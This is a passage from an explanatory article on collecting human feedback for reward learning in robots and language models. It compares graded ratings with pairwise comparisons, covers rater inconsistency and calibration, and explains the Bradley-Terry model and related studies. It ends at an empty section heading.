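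They then had the robots learn while a program rated them. R4 reached significantly higher final scores than all four rival methods on four of six tasks. On the two Quadruped tasks, its final scores were not reliably different from those of the older rating method. R4 used its own clip selection and rating schedule in these tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

The simulated scale also changed during training. On one Walker task, the first 40 ratings used 16 classes, with boundaries every 10 points at the bottom of the scale and up to 200 points apart at the top. The narrow classes at the bottom separated bad attempts from slightly less bad ones early on, when nearly everything the robot did was poor. The program later merged the 16 classes into 10.

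In the user study, eight people, most with a background in computing, rated clips of the reaching arm, a hopping robot or both. They chose their own number of classes and could extend the scale, for example by giving a −1 to a clip worse than any they had given a 0. They used between 4 and 12 classes, with averages of 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for the hopping robot. These averages are close to Miller's figure, but people who use six classes can't necessarily tell them apart reliably.

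Kharyal and colleagues trained both methods on 100 ratings from each person for each robot. R4's average final score was −28 on the reaching task, compared with −45 for the older method. On the hopping task it was 1,410, compared with 724. These are large differences for a small study. However, the instructions described which behaviours were better, which probably made the ratings more consistent.

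Some participants put only one clip in a class. R4 builds each set by taking one clip from each class, so that clip appears in every set, while a clip from a class of 40 appears in one set in 40 on average. A single exceptional grade therefore strongly influences the learned order, even if it is a mistake.

An extendable scale also avoids the ceiling effect for order, because a rater who has already used her top class can add a higher one when she sees a better clip. R4 learns that the new clip belongs above the others, but not whether she considered it slightly better or ten times as good. The study had no group with a fixed scale, so it doesn't show whether the freedom to add classes improved the results.

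## How far can people's numbers be trusted and compared?

A reward model fitted to grades treats every 7 as the same amount of reward, no matter who gave it or when. People don't grade that consistently. A level grasp that deserves a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 could get other grades for several reasons.

| Problem | Grades for the same grasp |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 6, 8, 7 and 7 on four viewings |
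| Drift over a session | 7 at the start, 6 after 50 attempts, 5 after 100 |
| Influence of the previous attempt | 8 after a dropped box, 6 after a superb grasp |
| Different use of the scale | 9 from a lenient rater, 5 from a strict one |

Random noise does the least harm because averaging reduces it. If one rater's grades scatter around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, the average of four independent grades has a standard deviation of 0.5.

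Collecting more grades doesn't correct for drift in a rater's standards. Suppose the robot's typical grasp improves from 5 to 7 during a session while the rater becomes two points stricter. She gives it a 5 at both the start and the end, so the reward model learns that the new grasps are no better than the old ones. More grades from the end of the session only reinforce this error.

The previous attempt's influence on a grade tends to cancel out if the rater sees the attempts in random order. Differences between raters matter less if everyone grades everything. But if the lenient rater grades only the crooked grasps and gives them a 7 when they deserve a 5, while the strict rater grades only the level grasps and gives them a 5 when they deserve a 7, the robot learns to hold the box crooked.

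A program can detect drift in a person's grading by having them regrade a few old attempts during the session. Noise alone makes some of the new grades higher than the old ones and some lower, while drift moves most of them in the same direction.

### Grades depend on the other attempts

In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to explain how people's ratings depend on context. According to the theory, a person judges an item partly by where it lies between the worst and best items she has in mind, and partly by how many of the others it beats:

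J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. F is the share of the other items that it beats, and w is the weight on R and is often close to a half.

Suppose w is 0.5, the rater multiplies J by 10 to get her grade, and each grasp has a true quality between 0 and 100. Early in training she has seen eleven grasps, with qualities from 0 to 50. A grasp of quality 45 is 90% of the way up this range and is better than nine of the other ten, so it gets a 9. Later, the last eleven grasps she has seen range from 20 to 70. A grasp of quality 45 is now in the middle of the range and is better than only three of the others, so it gets a 4. To get a 9, a grasp needs a quality of about 65.

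If a reward model is trained on both sessions, its data include a 9 for a grasp of quality 45 and a 9 for a grasp of quality 65, so these grades don't train it to score the better grasp higher. Kharyal and colleagues let the rating classes in R4 change during training, and one reason they give is research on "response shift", the change in people's internal standards over time.

The theory also predicts that grades can change even when the range of quality stays the same. When grasps range in quality from 0 to 50, a grasp of quality 25 gets a 7 if it is better than nine of the other ten and a 3 if it is better than only one. Which grasps the program shows the rater may therefore affect her grades. A program that mostly shows promising attempts, as Daniel and colleagues' does, could make her stricter about ordinary ones.

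Irrelevant numbers can also influence a judgement. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Similarly, when people judge a series of tones, their answers often lean towards the previous tone, which is the opposite of the contrast in the table above. A program therefore can't correct for the influence of the previous attempt without first finding out whether grades shift towards it or away from it.

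The labels on a slider can also act as anchors. In a dog-training experiment reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), people answered on a continuous slider with five labelled points. About 79% of the answers fell on or very near a labelled point, so most people were in effect using a five-step scale.

### What people use rewards for

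Machine learners usually treat a reward as a judgement of what they have just done, but trainers may mean something else by it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied 18 people who taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. The trainers sent rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it.

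On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was doing the task correctly, so its progress doesn't explain the pattern. Several trainers said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on negative rewards because the robot showed no immediate reaction to them. A trainer who avoids the negative half of the scale has less room to separate poor attempts from terrible ones.

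Many trainers also used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, although the instructions described them as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf and so couldn't have been part of any progress so far. They apparently wanted the robot to pick it up. The learning algorithm ignored the link to the object and credited the reward to what the robot had just done, so even a large, sincere reward could strengthen the wrong action.

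Ho and colleagues asked whether people intend rewards as something for the learner to collect or as a comment on its last action. They had 39 people grade individual steps taken by virtual dogs, which were supposed to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. The scale ran from −1, a mild shock, to 1, a few treats.

If people use rewards to comment on behavior, it makes sense for them to reward every correct step, even though this can create the "positive circuits" that Knox and Stone described, which are loops with a positive total reward. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned +1.20 on average, including the punishments for entering the garden. Of the 39 trainers, 36 gave rewards that made the total for at least one loop positive.

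The trainers may not have noticed the loops. They did expect rewards to add up, since 35 of them said a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a dog that seemed to learn the route and then walked the six-step loop on the final day. They still gave it +0.67 on average for the loop, but they saw it only once, so they had little chance to change their approach. The idea that rewards are comments fits the results better than the idea that they are incentives, but some trainers may have wanted to give incentives and miscalculated.

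People also differed in which steps they rewarded. In the first experiment, one group of 15 trainers rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 mostly rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even if it led away from the house. The two groups gave opposite feedback for the same step, so rescaling their numbers would not make them agree.

The same correct step also earned less as training went on. In a longer experiment, 41 people trained a dog over 13 simulated days, and the dog followed the route perfectly from day 5 to day 11. The average reward for each correct step before the final one fell from about 0.89 to 0.43. The trainers kept track of how well the dog was doing. While its ability was still changing, their daily estimates of it had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true value. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015),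 an earlier report on this research, suggests that some trainers were trying to wean the dog off rewards.

### Is an inflated grade an error or a message?

A grade of 900 for a passable grasp is an error if it is supposed to measure the grasp's quality, but it may be sensible if the rater meant "do more of that". *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a trainer who greatly rewards a slightly better action and stops once the learner takes it consistently. White and colleagues point out that a rater can also give a high rating to a clip showing a rarely seen situation, to encourage the robot to explore it.

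The effect of such a message depends on the learner. COACH has no reward model, so a rater can give a burst of encouragement and stop once it has worked. A reward model is trained on stored ratings, so it may keep predicting a high reward for the passable grasp long after the rater has come to expect better.

A reward model can rank attempts in the wrong order if people grade each one relative to the robot's current average, as MacGlashan and colleagues think people do. Suppose a crooked grasp worth 4 gets +3 when the average is 1, and a superb grasp worth 8 gets +1 when the average is 7. A model trained on these grades as measures of quality predicts a higher reward for the crooked grasp. It ranks the superb grasp higher only if the program first adds the average at the time back to each grade, which recovers the values 4 and 8.

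To do this, the program would need to know the robot's average on the rater's own scale. It could occasionally ask her how well the robot is doing overall, since the dog trainers answered a similar question accurately. Ho and colleagues did not test this correction, and it would make the ratings worse if the rater was already grading quality. Asking two separate questions would be simpler: how good was the attempt, and how strongly does the rater want to encourage it?

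### How well do raters agree?

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) directly compared ratings and pairwise judgements in a machine translation experiment. They wanted to know why a translation system had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of an online shop, and suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

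One study used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations chosen to be similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated single translations from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Another 14 chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. To measure how consistent each student was, the study repeated 200 of the 800 single translations and 100 of the 400 pairs.

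Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement therefore gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

| Agreement | Five-point ratings | Pairwise judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after standardising each person's ratings | 0.28 | – |
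| Of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |

Agreement between raters was low, and almost the same whether they rated translations or compared them. People who compared translations were more consistent with their own earlier judgments than people who rated them, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few raters. People also found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, against 4.8 for rating.

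The last row is only weak evidence in favour of ratings, because Kreutzer and colleagues kept a different share of the raters in each task and used different cut-offs for self-consistency. When they removed the translations that raters disagreed about most, comparisons were slightly ahead, at 0.35 against 0.32.

They then fitted a reward model to each kind of judgement and measured how its predicted rewards for new translations correlated with the amount of editing each translation needed to match a human one. Better translations should need less editing, so a good model's rewards should have a strongly negative correlation with it. The correlation was −0.22 for the model fitted to ratings and −0.13 for the one fitted to pairwise judgements. Training the translation system with the rating model raised its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while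 training with the pairwise model raised it to 27.8.

This advantage seems more likely to come from the amount of information in each judgement, or from the way the models learned from it, than from more reliable raters. When Kreutzer and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on automatic scores, which contain no human inconsistency, the gap was even larger, at −0.26 against −0.13. The study used small networks by today's standards, and its results may not carry over to current language models.

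In their 2026 user study, Kharyal and colleagues trained each reward model on one person's ratings, so they didn't have to combine different people's scales. They still report substantial variability between participants. Training separate models also requires enough ratings from every person, and it doesn't correct for drift.

### Correcting for the rater

In the translation study, Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each rater's grades using that person's own average and standard deviation. This removes differences in strictness and in how widely people spread their grades, but it can also remove real differences in quality.

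| Rater | Grades | Standardised grades |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, saw a mixture of attempts | 5, 7, 9 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |
| Strict, saw the same mixture | 1, 3, 5 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |
| Accurate, saw only poor attempts | 1, 2, 3 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |
| Accurate, saw only good attempts | 7, 8, 9 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |

The correction works for the first two raters but fails for the last two, where it puts the best of the poor attempts above the worst of the good ones, although the original grades of 3 and 7 were correct. This could easily happen in robot learning if one person grades the early attempts and another takes over once the robot has improved. The class boundaries in White and colleagues' method have a similar weakness, because they depend on how often each class appears in the ratings.

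Standardising can also erase how strongly a rater prefers one item, as it does in GRPO. If she grades three grasps at 100 and a fourth higher, the fourth's standardised grade is 1.7 whether she wrote 200 or 900.

These problems may help explain why such corrections have had mixed results. Standardising raised agreement in the translation study, where the students' ratings came from shuffled sets of 200 translations. But Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". A conference reviewer usually scores only a handful of papers, so their average score depends as much on the papers as on the reviewer.

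A safer method is to have every rater grade a few of the same attempts. If the lenient rater gives two shared grasps 5 and 9 and the strict one gives them 2 and 4, each point on the strict scale equals two points on the lenient one. A strict 3 then becomes a lenient 7, and the program can convert the other grades even if the two people graded different attempts. But this assumes a straight line relates the two scales. Wang and Shah give an example where this assumption would fail badly, with one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 corresponding to another's 0.1 and 0.9.

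### Information in badly calibrated grades

Wang and Shah proved that people's grades contain useful information beyond the order of each person's own grades, even when nobody knows how the raters' scales relate and each rater grades just one item.

Suppose two grasps have true qualities of 0.3 and 0.7. Rater A reports the quality exactly and rater B always adds 1. A coin toss decides who grades which grasp. B's grade is always higher, so a program that picks the grasp with the higher grade is right only half the time, when B grades the better one.

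But the gap between the grades still carries information. It is 1.4 when B grades the better grasp (1.7 against 0.3) and only 0.6 when B grades the worse one (1.3 against 0.7). Wang and Shah's program therefore picks the grasp with the higher grade with a probability that grows with the gap g, for example

½(1 + g/(1 + g))

It picks the right grasp 79% of the time in the first case and 31% of the time in the second, or about 55% overall.

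This beats guessing for any two raters who would each grade the better grasp higher than the worse one. At most one of the two assignments can then give the worse grasp the higher grade, and if one does, the gap between the grades is larger under the other. The program is therefore more likely to follow the grades when they are right than when they are wrong.

The randomness is necessary because any fixed rule fails for some pair of raters. A program that picked the higher grade when the gap exceeded 1 and the lower grade otherwise would always be right in this example. But if both raters were accurate, the gap would be 0.4 and the program would always be wrong. Wang and Shah also show that, for some groups of raters, averages and medians do no better than guessing, however large the group.

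The randomised rule protects against badly calibrated raters, but it does worse than picking the higher grade when raters are well calibrated. With two accurate raters, picking the higher grade always finds the better grasp, while the randomised rule finds it only 64% of the time. In simulations with random qualities, the randomised rule made about 25% fewer mistakes than guessing when both raters were accurate, and about 9% fewer when one rater always added 1.

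Wang and Shah extend the idea to longer rankings in which each rater scores two items. If every true order is equally likely, a method that uses the scores is more likely to find the right order than any method that uses only the rankings. In their simulations, the advantage shrank as the number of items grew.

For a reward model, the result recovers some information about which attempt is better but not how much better, so it can't be used to tell whether a 9 should be a peak. It also assumes that each rater's grades always rise with a single true quality, which can fail if a rater drifts or rewards improvement instead of quality. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind. They warn that people who spend very little time on each answer may give scores that contradict their own rankings, which could apply to the rapid ratings in White and colleagues' user study.

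## What is gained and lost by asking for comparisons instead?

Comparisons need no scale, so they avoid several of the problems with grades. A rater who has grown stricter during a session will still pick a level grasp over a crooked one when she sees them side by side. A lenient rater and a strict one will probably both pick it too, and because there is no top grade, they can still prefer a new grasp to the best one so far. But a rater can't say whether the level grasp is slightly better or far better, and a learner that averages rewards still needs the size of that difference.

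### Turning choices into rewards

Many methods estimate the distances with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every attempt has a hidden reward, and that the chance of preferring attempt A to attempt B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the model to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People compared clips one or two seconds long. A neural network predicted a reward for each moment of a clip, and the training software added these up.

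The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If d is the winner's predicted reward minus the loser's, the loss is log(1 + exp(−d)). Its slope shows how strongly the comparison pulls the two rewards apart.

| d | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
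| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The pull of a comparison never exceeds 1, however wrong the model was, and it fades once the model agrees with the choice. The pull of a grade under squared error has no such limit, and it stops only when the prediction reaches the grade. A rater who is thrilled by a grasp can therefore use a grade to set how high the reward should peak, but can use a comparison only to indicate that the grasp should score higher than the alternative.

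Christiano and colleagues also let people call two clips equally good. The program counts this as half a win for each clip, which pulls d towards 0.

### Distance from consistency

The reward model learns how far apart to score two attempts from how consistently one beats the other. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the best-fitting difference in score is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.4 for a 60% win rate, 1.1 for 75%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

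Suppose a rater prefers a crooked grasp to a dropped box 90% of the time, and a level grasp to a crooked one 75% of the time. If the dropped box has a reward of 0, the crooked grasp gets 2.2 and the level grasp 3.3. An even chance of a dropped box or a level grasp is worth 1.65, so the learner chooses the certain crooked grasp. If the rater instead picks the level grasp over the crooked one 99% of the time, the level grasp's reward rises to 6.8 and the gamble is worth 3.4, so the learner takes the gamble. But the level grasp may be worth no more to the rater than before, since she might pick it more often only because someone moved the camera and made the tilt easier to see.

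*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two pairs of language model answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People would pick the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

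They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, so nobody can observe how often each would win. A reward model has to pool judgments of similar pairs, often made by different people. The difference between two answers' rewards then partly measures how widely people agree. An improvement that everyone slightly likes can get a larger difference than one that 60% of people badly need and 40% mildly dislike.

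A rater's order of preference can reveal something about the relative sizes of rewards when a clip contains several events. Suppose a rater prefers a clip with one successful lift and two bumps against the table to a clip where nothing happens, but prefers the empty clip once there are three bumps. If a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards for its events, the reward for the lift must be between two and three times the penalty for a bump. Comparisons between answers to the same question don't provide such evidence about trade-offs between questions, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that order alone cannot determine those trade-offs.

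### When one attempt always wins

If A wins every comparison with B, the loss keeps falling as the difference d between their rewards grows, so no finite value of d fits best. A single comparison has the same effect when nothing opposes it, though d grows slowly. If each pass through the data increases d by the current pull, d reaches 5 after about 150 passes and 10 after about 22,000.

One mistaken click can therefore matter a great deal when one response nearly always wins. If it wins 99 comparisons out of 100, the fitted difference in reward is 4.6, but if it wins all 100, the difference grows without limit. Going from 50 wins to 51 changes the difference by only 0.04.

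Developers usually keep the differences finite with regularisation. With a penalty of 0.05d², unanimous comparisons of the same two attempts give these results:

| Unanimous comparisons | Fitted difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 |

The height now depends on the penalty and on how often the program asked, neither of which reflects how much the rater cares. Differences in height can have large effects on the policy. In the earlier example, a language model gives one answer once in a thousand times and has a KL penalty with τ equal to 1. If that answer's reward is 3.4 higher than the rest, the best policy gives it about 3% of the time. If it is 7.2 higher, the best policy gives it about 58% of the time. Comparisons can therefore produce rewards as steep as those from an extremely large grade.

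Christiano and colleagues regularised their networks and adjusted the strength of the penalty using held-out comparisons. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a person's chance of error doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better. The predicted chance that a person chooses a given clip therefore always lies between 5% and 95%.

That has two opposite effects. A very surprising choice loses most of its pull, as a distant outlier does under Student-t noise. At d = −5, the pull drops from 0.99 to 0.11. But fairly consistent choices imply larger differences, because the model now counts some of the losses as random answers. A win rate of 90% gives a difference of 2.8 instead of 2.2, and at a win rate of 95% the difference already grows without limit.

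They then rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed standard deviation before training the policy. This rescaling leaves a peak just as high relative to the other rewards.

### The case for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring, especially for robot movements, but they report no figures. The translation study found mixed evidence on rater reliability.

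In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) start from the difficulty of choosing numerical rewards. Small changes to the numbers can lead to very different behaviour, and some events seem to call for an infinite penalty. In a cancer-treatment problem, the learner should put avoiding a patient's death above everything else, but standard algorithms fail with infinite rewards, so the programmer has to choose an arbitrary finite number. An expert who compares treatments can avoid choosing a number by preferring any course in which the patient lives to any in which the patient dies.

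Asking for comparisons helps less than it seems to if the learner then fits a numerical reward to them. The expert would always prefer to avoid a death, so the size of the penalty for a death would depend on the regularisation. The penalty would still be arbitrary, and this may be harder to notice because nobody set it explicitly.

Wirth and colleagues give each preference its own weight in their general formula, since some preferences matter more than others. They suggest that choices involving high-risk behaviour may need larger weights to prevent serious accidents. All the methods they surveyed gave every preference the same weight, although many collected preferences mainly about the best attempts, which has a similar effect.

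Wirth and colleagues also discuss the numerical grades that Daniel and colleagues used. Grades contain more information than an order, because a program can always work out the order from the grades but can't recover the grades from the order. Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can reliably convey that extra information.

### The replies

White and colleagues repeat Daniel and colleagues' two complaints, that a comparison yields only one bit of information and doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one option. They add that a person comparing two poor attempts can't indicate that both are bad. The comparison then doesn't show how far the learner still is from what the person wants, and White and colleagues think the learner may settle more easily on a mediocre solution.

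*To Rate or Not To Rate*, a 2021 study of how to evaluate computer-generated gestures, similarly warns that a poor method may win nearly every comparison with a very poor one, so a high win rate doesn't show that a method is good.

In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to every reward leaves every difference unchanged, so the constant cannot be inferred from the choices. Yet the constant can change which policy is best when attempts differ in length, as in the earlier example of wandering. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making every episode the same length, although their reason was that the moment an episode ends can reveal what the task is.

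The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. Five grasps make 10 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. A program needn't ask about all of them, but it needs a chain of comparisons that links every attempt to every other. If a rater never compares a morning grasp with an afternoon one, her choices don't show which group is better. A reward model may infer this by generalising from similar features. If it can't, comparisons protect against drift only if the program sometimes pairs an old attempt with a new one.

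### Do people compare more accurately than they score?

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numerical answers or to choose the larger of two items. They then turned the numerical answers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

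| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
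| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no correct answers, so an error there means that workers disagreed. Comparing gave fewer errors than rating on every task, but only slightly fewer for taglines, the task that depends most on taste.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and checking which score is higher. People can easily see that one circle is bigger than another, for example, without knowing what share of the box either one fills. If people did compare by scoring, asking them for scores should lose nothing.

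The time savings are harder to interpret because workers who compared saw the questions in pairs, so they probably gave fewer answers. If each photograph appeared in one pair, the comparing group made five judgements in 31 seconds (about 6 seconds each), and the scoring group made ten in 70 seconds (about 7 seconds each). In White and colleagues' later user study, a comparison took longer than a rating.

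The error rates also ignore the sizes of the scores. If a worker guesses 300 kilometres for one distance between cities and 3,000 for another, turning those answers into a choice keeps only which is larger. Shah and colleagues therefore also studied mathematically how well each method can recover the underlying qualities. In their model, scores and comparisons both contain bell-shaped noise, and comparing is better overall when the noise in comparisons is low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that which method is better depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, but not on the number of items or judgements.

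The theorem from 2014 rarely settles a practical case. Suppose every item's quality is within half a standard deviation of the comparison noise from the average. The theorem then guarantees that comparing is better if the scoring noise has more than about 280 times the variance of the comparison noise, and that scoring is better if the ratio is below about 0.0001. Between these limits, it doesn't determine which is better. The upper bound on the error from comparisons also worsens when qualities differ greatly, because the outcomes become almost certain and probabilities close to 0 or 1 are hard to estimate.

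Shah and colleagues fitted both models to their workers' answers and found that comparisons gave more accurate estimates on tasks where the comparison noise was low enough. They recommend first measuring the noise on a few questions with known answers. A developer could do this for circles but usually not for grasps, because the correct reward for a grasp is what the developer is trying to find out.

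Language models that act as judges may also do better at comparing than at scoring. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from comparisons made by five models agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores from 1 to 7. The measure counts a tie as half right, so some of the gap may come from ties on the coarse 1-to-7 scale. The result covers only machine judges and the order of their judgements.

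### Which kind of feedback trains a better policy?

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that human comparisons could train fairly complex behaviour. With 700 comparisons, their learner nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. With 900 comparisons from one of the researchers, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips. Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds.

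They tested scores from a program, but not from people. The program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict these totals with squared error. On the robot tasks, with 700 labels, this worked much worse than learning from the same program's comparisons. On the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

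Those scores contained no human error, so more consistent raters can't explain why comparisons worked better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues think the scores were hard to predict because the scale of the rewards varied so much. This is consistent with squared error's sensitivity to large values. A bounded rating scale or a robust loss might have reduced the advantage of comparisons, but the researchers tested neither.

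White and colleagues also used a program as the rater. On Walker, with 1,000 judgements, ratings with five or six classes trained better policies than comparisons did. On Quadruped, with 2,000 judgements, ratings with two or three classes did better. A developer wouldn't know the best number of classes in advance.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test in ten simulated environments, with six kinds of feedback that a program derived from the true reward. For ratings, the program divided the range of returns into ten equal parts and graded each clip from 1 to 10. For comparisons, it picked the clip with the higher return and left out pairs with nearly equal returns. The reward models were trained on ratings using squared error loss and on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss.

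Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The best results usually came from judgements about groups of similar situations, whether the program gave each group a number or compared two groups. What the program judged seems to have mattered more than whether it answered with a number or a choice.

Regression on ratings did much better in the later study than regression on true totals did in 2017. The fixed 1-to-10 scale may explain part of the difference, but that study also used far more data and trained its reward models in advance.

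Metz and colleagues then added comparable amounts of noise to each kind of feedback. In the two environments they show in detail, the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both became clearly less accurate. This simulation can't settle whether comparisons work better with people, because the main argument for comparisons is that people make fewer errors when they compare, and the simulation gave both kinds of feedback similar noise. The accuracy of a learned reward also poorly predicted how well the final policy performed, and moderate noise sometimes improved the policy.

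A developer can also collect both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) argues that cheap ratings quickly provide rough information about many items, while more expensive comparisons separate the best ones, which ratings often fail to tell apart. Wirth and colleagues mention that an earlier method for robots, by Kupcsik and colleagues, did better with both than with either alone, but call for more tests with people.

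### Grasping from preferences

*Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues, 2018) presents a comparison-based counterpart to Daniel and colleagues' work on graded grasps. Both methods use outcome features, a Gaussian process and relative entropy policy search, but in the later one a person says which of two successive attempts was better instead of grading each one.

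The Gaussian process prior places rewards near zero, which keeps the estimated differences between them finite even if one attempt always wins. The learner requests a comparison only if the predicted change to the reward model exceeds a threshold. In a simulated ball-throwing task, raising this threshold cut the number of comparisons in 200 throws from about 60 to about 10, while the final reward fell only from about 2.05 to 1.85.

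In the grasping task, a simulated arm and hand had to choose among three types of grasp and improve each one. They started with 12 examples of each type, whose settings the researchers had chosen manually. After 250 attempts, the success rate rose from 58% to 89%, averaged over three runs.

This differed from the three successful box trials in almost every way, not only in the kind of feedback, so comparing them doesn't show that either kind is better.

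| | Daniel and colleagues | Pinsler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Numerical grades | Choices between two attempts |
| Source of feedback | The researchers | A program |
| Robot | Real | Simulated |
| Outcome features | Fingertip forces | How far the object moved and turned |
| Types of grasp | One | Three |
| Attempts | 150 | About 250 |

The features alone could have made a large difference. Pinsler and colleagues gave their model the change in the object's orientation directly, an input the real robot's reward model did not receive. They also don't report how many comparisons the grasping task needed, so readers can't compare the amount of feedback with the 6 to 27 grades in the box trials.

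The simulated rater also fit the reward model's assumption that bigger differences in reward lead to more consistent choices, because the program added random noise to each attempt's true reward and picked the higher total. A person who noticed tilted boxes as reliably as dropped ones would break that assumption, and the learner could then treat a slight tilt as being as bad as a drop. Pinsler and colleagues left tests with human teachers for future work.

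## Can a comparison also say how much better?

In a graded comparison, a rater picks the better of two attempts and also indicates how much better it is. Knowing how much better could settle the earlier choice between a decent grasp every time and an even chance of a poor grasp or the best one. The gamble is better on average only if the best grasp improves on a decent one by more than a decent grasp improves on a poor one.

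### A slider between two attempts

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice with a slider. A person watches two robot movements, P and Q, and moves the slider towards the one she prefers. The slider's position ψ runs from −1 (a strong preference for Q) to 1 (a strong preference for P), and 0 means no preference.

The reward of a movement is a weighted sum of a few features, such as its speed, and the learner has to find the weights. A person who made no errors would set the slider at

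ψ = (R_P − R_Q)/(αδ)

or at the nearer end if the result falls outside the range from −1 to 1. δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available movements. α lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of that largest difference that this person already treats as a strong preference.

Suppose a rater compares a level but rough grasp with a crooked but gentle one and sets the slider at 0.5 in favor of the level grasp. She then compares a level grasp with a crooked one, both gentle, and sets it at 0.75, again in favor of the level grasp. From her choices alone, the learner could infer only that being level matters, and that it matters more than being gentle. From the slider positions, the learner can also infer that being level is worth three times as much. Being level is worth 0.75αδ, which is 0.5αδ more than being gentle, so being gentle is worth 0.25αδ. The learner doesn't need to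 know αδ to work out this ratio.

This fails if the rater reaches the end of the slider at too small a difference. With α at 0.5, the same person would push the slider to the end both times, and the learner could infer only that both differences are at least half of the largest one.

Real people are less exact, so the model adds bell-shaped noise to the slider position and rounds the result to the nearest step. The learner assigns a probability to every combination of weights and α. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights and α would have put the slider there. Its final estimate is the average of the weights under these probabilities.

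### Did the slider help?

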